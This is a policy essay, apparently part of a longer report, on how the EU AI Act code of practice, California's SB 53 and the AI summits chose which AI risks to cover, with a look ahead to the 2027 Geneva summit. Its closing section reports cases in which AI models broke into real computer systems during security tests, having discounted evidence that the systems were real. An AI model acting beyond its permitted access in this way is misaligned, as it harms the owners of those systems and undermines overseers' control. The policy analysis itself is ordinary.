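The legal requirements behind OpenAI's second list of risks come from the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. European legislators agreed on a definition of the risks that matter and left a group of independent experts to work out which risks it covers, while California's legislators listed the risks in the statute.

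### What the EU means by systemic risk

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". EU lawmakers defined the phrase differently from the International AI Safety Report, in a passage quoted in full by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. A risk is systemic if:

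- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- it can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other firms build on it.

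Suppose a model marks down job applications written in a regional dialect. This affects a fundamental right, and if thousands of employers use products built on the model, its reach is enormous. But a much weaker model might have the same fault, so the risk is arguably not "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. Most of the later dispute was about cases like this.

Some of the AI Act's language came from other convenors. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that Recital 110, which explains systemic risk, comes almost entirely from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, including its references to bias, discrimination and privacy. Laura Caroli, a co-author, helped write the Act as a European Parliament adviser. Before Bletchley, British officials had left bias to the Hiroshima process and other forums, and through that process it reached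 the text of a law. The Act and the British definition of frontier AI both use the words "match or exceed", but the shared wording alone doesn't show that EU lawmakers copied the British definition.

### The chairs and their powers

The Act left the list of systemic risks to a code of practice. The European AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft it, looking for people with expertise, experience and no financial interests. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security. Matthias Samwald led the group on assessing risks, Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake led the group on governance. Schaake had previously chaired the Bletchley roundtable on society.

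About 1,000 people and organisations took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They could comment, but the chairs wrote the text. The chairs' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held workshops for AI companies and met representatives of governments and the European Parliament. In March 2025, at the start of the last round, the Commission said the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society.

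The AI Office kept some control over the code. It gave the chairs legal advice, and it would assess with a board of member states whether the finished code was adequate. In a note in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office pointed out that systemic risk must mean the same thing for every company, including those that don't sign the code. It suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in the office's own guidelines. The list stayed in the code, so the chairs remained responsible for it.

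### From six compulsory risks to four

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. The second draft listed five, and the third draft and final version listed four. In the table, "to consider" means that companies must think about a risk when they look for further systemic risks.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
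|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | Not listed separately | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, with disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
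| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | To consider |
| Privacy | Suggested | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Environment | Suggested | To consider | Optional | To consider |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | To consider |

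The chairs had narrowed the entry on discrimination before they removed it from the compulsory list. In both early drafts it covered only illegal discrimination on a large scale. In December they added that it excluded deliberate misuse of a model and the lawful exercise of free expression.

They also kept manipulation on the list but narrowed its definition. The first draft mentioned misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". By July 2025, the risk was defined as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people making high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that accidentally gives the wrong election dates would not fit that definition, though companies must still consider "false content" as a possible further risk.

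Companies had to define tiers of increasing danger for compulsory risks, including a tier they would consider unacceptable, but not for the risks moved to the optional list in March. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that outside assessors would also examine only the risks that a company had itself identified. Nobody else therefore had to check a company's decision that, for example, discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model.

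### The chairs' reasons and the replies

The chairs gave three main reasons for the March list. Two are reported in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission from 16 organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European Writers' Council.

One reason was that the chairs wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories of the letter replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Companies' existing practice is a poor guide to what a law should cover if the law is meant to make them do more than they already do.

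The chairs also argued that other laws dealt better with the optional risks. British officials had said much the same before Bletchley, but the EU could point to binding laws. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's own rules on fundamental rights apply mostly to finished AI systems in high-risk uses. A firm that builds such a system may be unable to fix a fault in the underlying model.
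- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.
- Whether data protection law applies to a particular model depends on a case-by-case judgement of whether the model is anonymous.

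CDT had an interest in finding gaps in the law, but its account of who falls under each law is specific and easy to check. The chairs were right that other laws covered some of the harm, but wrong that those laws replaced a duty on the model's developer.

The last reason was legal. The chairs read the AI Act's definition as covering only risks that come from the most advanced capabilities. They repeated this in a July statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calling it "the core component" of the definition. They had assumed throughout that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

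Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected in a March letter to the Commission, accusing the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). These lawmakers are a good source on what they intended, but the text they agreed includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which the civil society letter leaves out when it quotes the definition. CDT makes a stronger argument on the chairs' own terms, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but became more prejudiced against its speakers. If that result holds for current models, some discrimination grows with capability.

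The chairs had put discrimination on the compulsory list in November and December 2024 under the same definition, so although the definition allowed them to take discrimination off, it didn't require them to.

Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate may have influenced the change. The third draft came out a month after JD Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, which is consistent with Benifei's explanation. The timing is equally consistent with pressure from companies, whose comments on the second draft were due in mid-January. The civil society signatories feared that the chairs were weakening the code to get as many companies as possible to sign.

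Because the code is voluntary, the chairs needed signatures, much as a summit host does, and they may have shortened the list of risks before any company refused to sign.

At least one company, Hugging Face, disliked the list for a different reason, which some campaigners shared. It objected to the selection of risks in both the first and third drafts. *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, warned that work on the chosen risks would take resources from those "more grounded in recent evidence". CDT (2024) had similarly complained that the list heavily favoured national security and catastrophic risks over more concrete ones.

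### Where the four risks came from

The chairs published their selection criteria in the second draft. Some came from the Act, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it could happen fast or be irreversible. There were also practical criteria. A risk should be "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks", companies should be able to assess it, and someone should already have shown how to do so.

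The chairs named the Hiroshima code, the interim edition of Bengio's scientific report, and work by the UN and the OECD as examples of such frameworks. They did not name any summit declaration. Discrimination can't have been dropped because of the scientific report, since the interim and January 2025 editions both had a section on bias. The civil society letter quoted the 2025 edition against the draft that Bengio had helped to write. A year later the report had lost its section on bias too, which would have made it harder to quote in this way.

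The practical criteria favour risks that already have tests, and company frameworks and AI institutes had concentrated on weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international obligations they "should already comply with". The summits therefore had an indirect influence, because the Seoul commitments had spread the company frameworks that the chairs relied on.

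Manipulation fits this account less well. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text, and few other companies had ever tracked it. The chairs still kept manipulation on the compulsory list, possibly because the Act is partly meant to protect democracy. That would also explain why California, whose definition doesn't include that aim, left manipulation out.

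### The final code

The critics won a partial concession. Under the final version of July 2025, signatories must draw on the broader list, which was previously optional, when they compile possible systemic risks. The list now includes mental health and the concentration of power. Signatories then decide whether each possible risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant in the EU market and able to spread at scale.

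In the dialect example, a company would have to put discrimination on its initial list, but could remove it if the company concluded that weaker models had the same fault. It could not remove biological weapons, even if it thought its model would not help an attacker. It would still have to develop scenarios, test the model and justify its conclusion to the AI Office.

Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the result as a "compromise" but worried about how it would work in practice.

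The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories as of January 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had declined to sign. IBM and Mistral had both promised a safety framework at Seoul, but METR did not count either as having published one. Under the code, they must give the AI Office an unredacted framework if they offer a model with systemic risk, so the law may make them produce one despite their missing the Seoul deadline.

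Meta still has to obey the AI Act. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that companies that haven't signed the code must show compliance in other ways and may face closer scrutiny. The duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies are still working out what some of the duties involve. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at its third meeting, the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

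### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Legislators defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

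- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second condition, a lack of human oversight, narrows the list. If criminals used a model to plan a $2 billion cyberattack but directed every step themselves, the attack would cause enough damage to qualify but would not meet this condition. The EU code covers this case because its definition of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

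New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed to align it with California's law, which included lowering the threshold for deaths and injuries to 50 people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

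None of the summit declarations contains numbers like these. The clearest predecessor of the Californian definition is an earlier state bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by autonomous models. After vetoing it, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and legislators credited that group in the text of SB 53. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the writing of the group's report, was also a vice-chair of the EU code, though he worked on transparency and copyright. As with the company frameworks, there is more evidence of shared experts than of copying from a summit text.

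Companies can also borrow from the EU code in turn. METR (2025) published a sample framework that draws mainly on the code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies. A company that adopts the sample will use a list that experts derived partly from other companies' lists.

At least one proposal in Congress is broader. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covers loss of control and foreign adversaries' use of AI as a weapon. Its definition of an adverse incident also includes serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any proposal to regulate frontier AI.

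### When a risk is missing from a law

A summit host can restore a risk that the previous host left out by adding a sentence to the next declaration. Adding a risk to a law is much harder. In California, the legislature would have to amend SB 53 or pass a separate statute, as the state did for companion chatbots in October 2025. That statute requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

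The European code leaves regulators more room to act. The AI Office can ask for an update, but existing signatories would have to agree, so a company could refuse a longer list. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. The office could also publish guidelines on what systemic risk means, as it suggested in December 2024. Or it could challenge a company that had dropped discrimination from its list, since the duty to assess systemic risks comes from the Act and signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The office would then have to show that discrimination met the definition of systemic risk, a question the chairs have already settled for the four compulsory risks.

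## Should a convenor keep the list of risks short or make it broad?

Risks left out of a law are hard to add later, so anyone writing an early list has a reason to make it long. But governments are more likely to agree on something specific if they discuss only a few subjects.

Velasco and colleagues described three possible scopes for the summit series. It could cover only the governance of the most advanced AI, as at Bletchley. It could add the benefits of advanced AI, as at Seoul. Or, as France was about to do in Paris, it could include subjects that have little to do with the most advanced systems, such as everyday cybersecurity. They wanted the series to keep its focus on advanced AI.

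### The case for a short list

The first argument for a short list is that few other forums cover severe risks. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all discussed AI, but none of them concentrated on the most capable systems. If a summit discusses disinformation instead of loss of control, it repeats other people's work, and perhaps nobody will discuss loss of control. This argument is weaker now that the UN's scientific panel has published a brief on loss of control. The summits themselves haven't covered the subject reliably, since the Paris and New Delhi declarations left it out.

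Velasco and colleagues also argue that a clear scope helps people reach agreement. Their example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to stop producing and importing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The comparison is limited because nobody can test a model for loss of control the way a customs officer can test a shipment for a banned chemical, so even a short list of AI risks would leave a lot to argue about. Governments later added more chemicals to the protocol, which makes it a better example of starting with a short list than of keeping one.

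The summits' record is mixed. The Seoul ministers' statement was precise about weapons and loss of control, but it also covered energy use and unequal access.

A short list also allows a small meeting. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of 15 countries and the EU. The United States and China would both belong, and they have some common ground. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries and found experts in each who worried about AI escaping human control. Because they searched only for statements that acknowledged such risks, their findings don't show how common the worry was. The Chinese government also insisted that "no country should be left behind" in sharing AI's benefits, so it might not be satisfied with a list that covers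 only dangers.

The remaining argument for a short list is that other harms already have regulators. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) compares AI safety with the work of the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects that agency to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. But the comparison works only where other bodies handle those problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology found gaps even in Europe, which has more law on AI than most places.

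Albergotti also warned that putting bioweapons and the diversity of AI-generated pictures under one label would expose the work on weapons to political attack. A year later, the American institute dropped fairness but kept testing for weapons and cyberattack, so the work on severe risks survived the change in politics better than Albergotti had feared.

### The case for a broad list

People who want a broad list usually begin by comparing the evidence. Biased decisions and faked images have already harmed people, while a catastrophic loss of control has not happened. This argument has weakened as institutes have published test results and companies have reported incidents. It was always incomplete, since a risk can be worth discussing before it has hurt anyone.

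Surveys of experts support including severe risks, but not limiting the list to them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks from a list of 24 that worried them most for the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been at random (12.5%).

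Critics also say that a short list favours the people who wrote it. Velasco and colleagues would give the leading AI companies a place in the core group, and two of their co-authors work at Google DeepMind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that if safety means only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. But broad lists can also favour the people who write them: France, which put energy use on the Paris agenda, had low-carbon electricity to sell. The objection is therefore to letting one party write the list, whatever its length.

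A related complaint is that the people who suffer the harms are left out of the discussion. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made it in "AI safety on whose terms?", an article in *Science* in July 2023. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for studying AI as part of the wider society that uses it. The article, which Albergotti quotes, says that powerful technologies left unchecked serve profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. It concludes that "making advanced AI safe means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too". The trade unions and charities that wrote to Rishi Sunak before Bletchley made much the same complaint.

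No African or Latin American country is in the core group that Velasco and colleagues suggest. The best evidence on what African governments would ask for comes from Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They rated by hand how much each strategy emphasised development and safety. All 14 strategies scored high on development. Six scored low on safety, and only Morocco's and Nigeria's scored high. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

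A host who consulted these governments would probably get a broad list of risks and a request to discuss opportunity first, which is roughly what India offered in New Delhi. Iluobe and Selvan think the governments are making a mistake, and want more attention paid to what they call structural risks, including the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. They reject the idea that safety is a luxury for developed countries, because choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse.

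These findings don't settle the argument. Concentration of power and technological dependence were not on Britain's short list, so a host who followed Iluobe and Selvan's advice would still need a longer one. Iluobe and Selvan also thank participants at a conference of effective altruists, a movement known for its concern with catastrophic risk, and that connection may have made them quicker to notice what was missing. Public documents are also an uncertain guide to priorities. For example, they rated Ethiopia's strategy medium to high on safety but the country's speeches low.

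The most technical argument for a broad list is that severe and everyday harms can have the same cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in their training text. A developer who learns to filter one can probably filter the other. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers, found a similar overlap. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can affect a hospital's software as easily as a far more powerful system. The review left out the online forums where much of the work on existential risk appears, so it makes the field look more practical than it is.

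Shared causes justify adding some risks but not others. Bias, disinformation and the danger that a model will help someone build weapons all come partly from how developers train models. The electricity used by data centres and the loss of jobs to a model that works as intended have little in common with these risks. A convenor who wants to discuss energy or jobs needs a different argument, such as the number of people affected.

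### Can a broad list bury a risk?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that most researchers on AI bias are scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were stretching the word "safety" to cover more risks "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson replied that the word had always been broad. She said academics and corporate trust and safety teams had worked on a wide range of harms for years, and the British institute was the one trying to narrow the term.

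The summits partly support Yudkowsky's worry, but not his explanation. Severe risks disappeared from the declaration when the programme grew in Paris, but researchers on bias didn't run that summit and gained almost nothing from it. The agenda also grew at Seoul, and loss of control stayed in. So a broad list makes it easy for a host to drop a risk if it wants to, but doesn't cause it to do so.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more hopeful, saying that a broad definition only stops catastrophic risks from having priority automatically. Work on those risks will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, although they suspect it won't. This might be a sensible rule for a research funder, who can compare proposals on their merits. It is less reassuring at a summit, where the host also has to consider which risks the guests will agree to discuss.

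### Does talk of catastrophe distract people from present harm?

Supporters of a broad list have the opposite worry, that focusing on catastrophe takes attention away from other risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this complaint as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts people from the harm AI does now.

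They find the argument largely unsupported. ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than fear of extinction does, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing risks down. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024 while signing others on deepfakes. They accept that some trade-offs exist, since a developer could spend money removing bias from training data without making loss of control less likely. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check most of these examples.

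Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in a single style so that differences in the writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

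The frightening headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was in the second experiment, where those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

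These experiments are good evidence that reading about one danger doesn't make people stop caring about another, but they are much weaker evidence about summits. Participants could rate every harm ten out of ten, whereas a summit has a fixed number of hours to divide among harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

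Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword. They found 2,874 papers only on safety, 2,959 only on ethics and 609 on both, so safety had not pushed ethics out of academic publishing. However, two of the 12 conferences they chose specialise in ethics, which helps explain the even split.

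They also found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. A convenor who takes advice from only one of these groups may therefore hear little about the other's concerns. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

The British institute is probably the clearest case of work on one risk displacing work on another. With a small staff, it tested for severe risks first and left out the bias tests it had promised. But the institute existed because of concern about severe risks, and without that concern there might have been nobody to test for bias either.

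### One summit with two different lists

The choice of list affects much of a summit, including how long delegates can discuss each risk. Suppose a government has twelve hours of discussion over two days, divided equally among the risks. A short list of biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control would allow four hours for each. Adding disinformation, bias, job losses, energy use and unequal access would reduce that to an hour and a half.

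| | Short list | Broad list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Three | Eight |
| Guests | 16 delegations and eight AI companies | 90 delegations, with companies, unions, regulators and charities |
| One round of five-minute statements | Two hours | Seven and a half hours for the governments alone |
| Agenda | Everyone in one room, with four hours for each risk | Eight rooms at the same time, one for each risk |
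| Likely outputs | A shared threshold for holding back a model and a promise to report incidents | A general declaration, an observatory on jobs and a fund for computing power |

With the short list, everyone can speak twice on each risk, so a delegation can make a proposal and answer objections to it. With the broad list, a single round on one risk would take more than a day, so the host needs eight rooms. A ministry that can afford to send only two officials will miss six of the eight discussions. Many of these ministries will be from the poorer countries that the broad list was supposed to include. The host will also usually have to combine the eight sets of conclusions into one text, so a broad list can leave it with more control over the result than a short one.

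But the short list does not help an election commission that has to deal with faked recordings. Iluobe and Selvan write that altered audio clips helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. Kenya attended Bletchley but would not be one of the 16 delegations.

Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the summit into two tracks to get the benefits of both lists. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, while a larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. They admit that this may create artificial divisions. A more serious problem is that the larger group would mostly discuss opportunities, so the everyday harms that critics want on the agenda would have no obvious place in either track.

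It seems better to hear evidence on a broad list of risks and negotiate on a short one. On the first day, the host could invite people, including those who have already been harmed, to speak about all eight risks. On the second, governments and companies could work on the two or three risks they can act on together. The Bletchley programme came fairly close to this once officials added a roundtable on society.

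People whose risk is discussed but leads to no commitment could still fairly complain that the host was only being polite. To answer that complaint, the host would have to name a body to deal with each remaining risk and check beforehand that it has the powers and the intention to do so. Before the Bletchley summit, British officials named other bodies to deal with bias but did not check that those bodies could and would do it.

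## Who sets the agenda next, and could the host's power be limited?

Switzerland will host the next summit, the Geneva AI Summit, at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government chose the theme itself, as earlier hosts did. But it has more rivals than they had, because the UN, the French government and the presidents of the United States and China have all taken up AI risks elsewhere since the New Delhi summit.

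### What Switzerland has decided

On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government gave the summit a motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists these as using AI to make everyone better off and "fostering trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Neither priority names a risk. Taken literally, the word "use" would exclude much, including the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, which was unreleased and had no public users. The wording may just be loose, because ICTjournal's French account mentions the development of AI as well as its use.

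Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, is the government's delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations, helps shape the summit's practical focus, recruits prominent participants and can suggest initiatives to announce there. The government set the motto at the meeting where it appointed her, so she has to work within that motto.

The main event is expected to cost about 6 million francs, which Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls a rather small budget. Sponsors can add to it, but the government has ruled that their money will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes.

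That rule is useful but covers only money. digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digital technology, calls itself an official partner of the summit in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. It is also writing an AI Action Plan for Switzerland to speed up the responsible adoption of AI. Its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* describes the plan as "an instrumental tool in shaping an impactful agenda" for the summit. This is the association's hope, and there is no sign yet that the government shares it. Still, a host with a small budget needs partners to run events, and those partners can influence the programme without paying for it.

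The public could comment earlier on the Geneva summit than it could before Bletchley. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 55 written submissions. It appeared in April, four months before the government set the summit's direction. Like the British summary of 2023, it doesn't attribute views to anyone, so readers can't check whose advice the government took.

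At least one subject, human rights and fundamental rights, has become less prominent. In November 2025, these rights were to be one focus of the summit, according to S-GE's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). They are not among the two priorities of August 2026, although "trust" may be meant to include them.

### Severe risks in Geneva

The Swiss have left room for severe risks without promising to discuss them. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the communications office's page on the summit, says the framework should stay open enough to accommodate new developments. Anyone can propose a subject at the "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations in the months before the summit.

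The government seems less open to strict rules. In July Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for the summit, supported international AI regulation but wanted it as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reports that members of the Swiss lower house from every parliamentary group want global AI risks at the centre of the summit. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues submitted a motion that would oblige the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on the severe risks of the most capable AI. On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government opposed the motion while partly sharing the concern behind it. Parliament has the final say on motions, so it could still adopt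 this one.

Gerhard Andrey, another member of the lower house, wrote two weeks later that the summit must not end with just a group photo. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), he calls this a critical moment in human history.

All this will make the Geneva declaration easier to interpret than its predecessors. If it names no severe risk, the omission will meet Polsby's test, because the requests to name one and the host's reply are already on the public record.

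### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate than any summit host has chosen. According to the United Nations, it covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. Like all five summit texts, it therefore leaves out military use. The panel writes an annual report and may issue briefs on other subjects it considers important.

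More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call to join the UN panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026, so no single government picked the panel. No more than two members may have the same nationality. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who campaigns for press freedom and reliable information. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

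The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 and its brief on loss of control together cover a wide range of risks, so the panel has not had to choose between the short and broad lists that divided the summits. It can avoid that choice partly because it only assesses evidence. It has no declaration to negotiate and may not prescribe policy.

The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member and also includes companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue can't make or enforce rules. Its first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next will be in New York in 2027. A UN preview, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), presented the main question as whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm. This combines the concerns of Bletchley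 and New Delhi, which would be harder to do in a negotiated text. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that Rösti supported a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process at the Dialogue.

The UN may become a stronger rival. On 23 November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The Geneva summit falls in the middle of that year.

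### How loss of control and cyberattack came back

The two risks occurred together in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google each confirmed a similar case. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

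Company leaders then began asking for a slowdown. Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) connects these requests with growing fears of a rogue takeover. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Two days after the Euronews report, Bengio said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026).

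Several people with no part in the summit series now called meetings or made demands of their own:

- King Charles III invited leaders from OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to Scotland to discuss keeping AI under human control, as reported by Gioino (2026), in *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players*. They made no commitments, according to Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.
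- A group of 22 heads of state and government demanded stricter international oversight of the most capable systems. Reich (2026), in *Staatschefs fordern eine strenge Kontrolle von KI*, adds that critics thought their three-point plan would only look like a solution.
- The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

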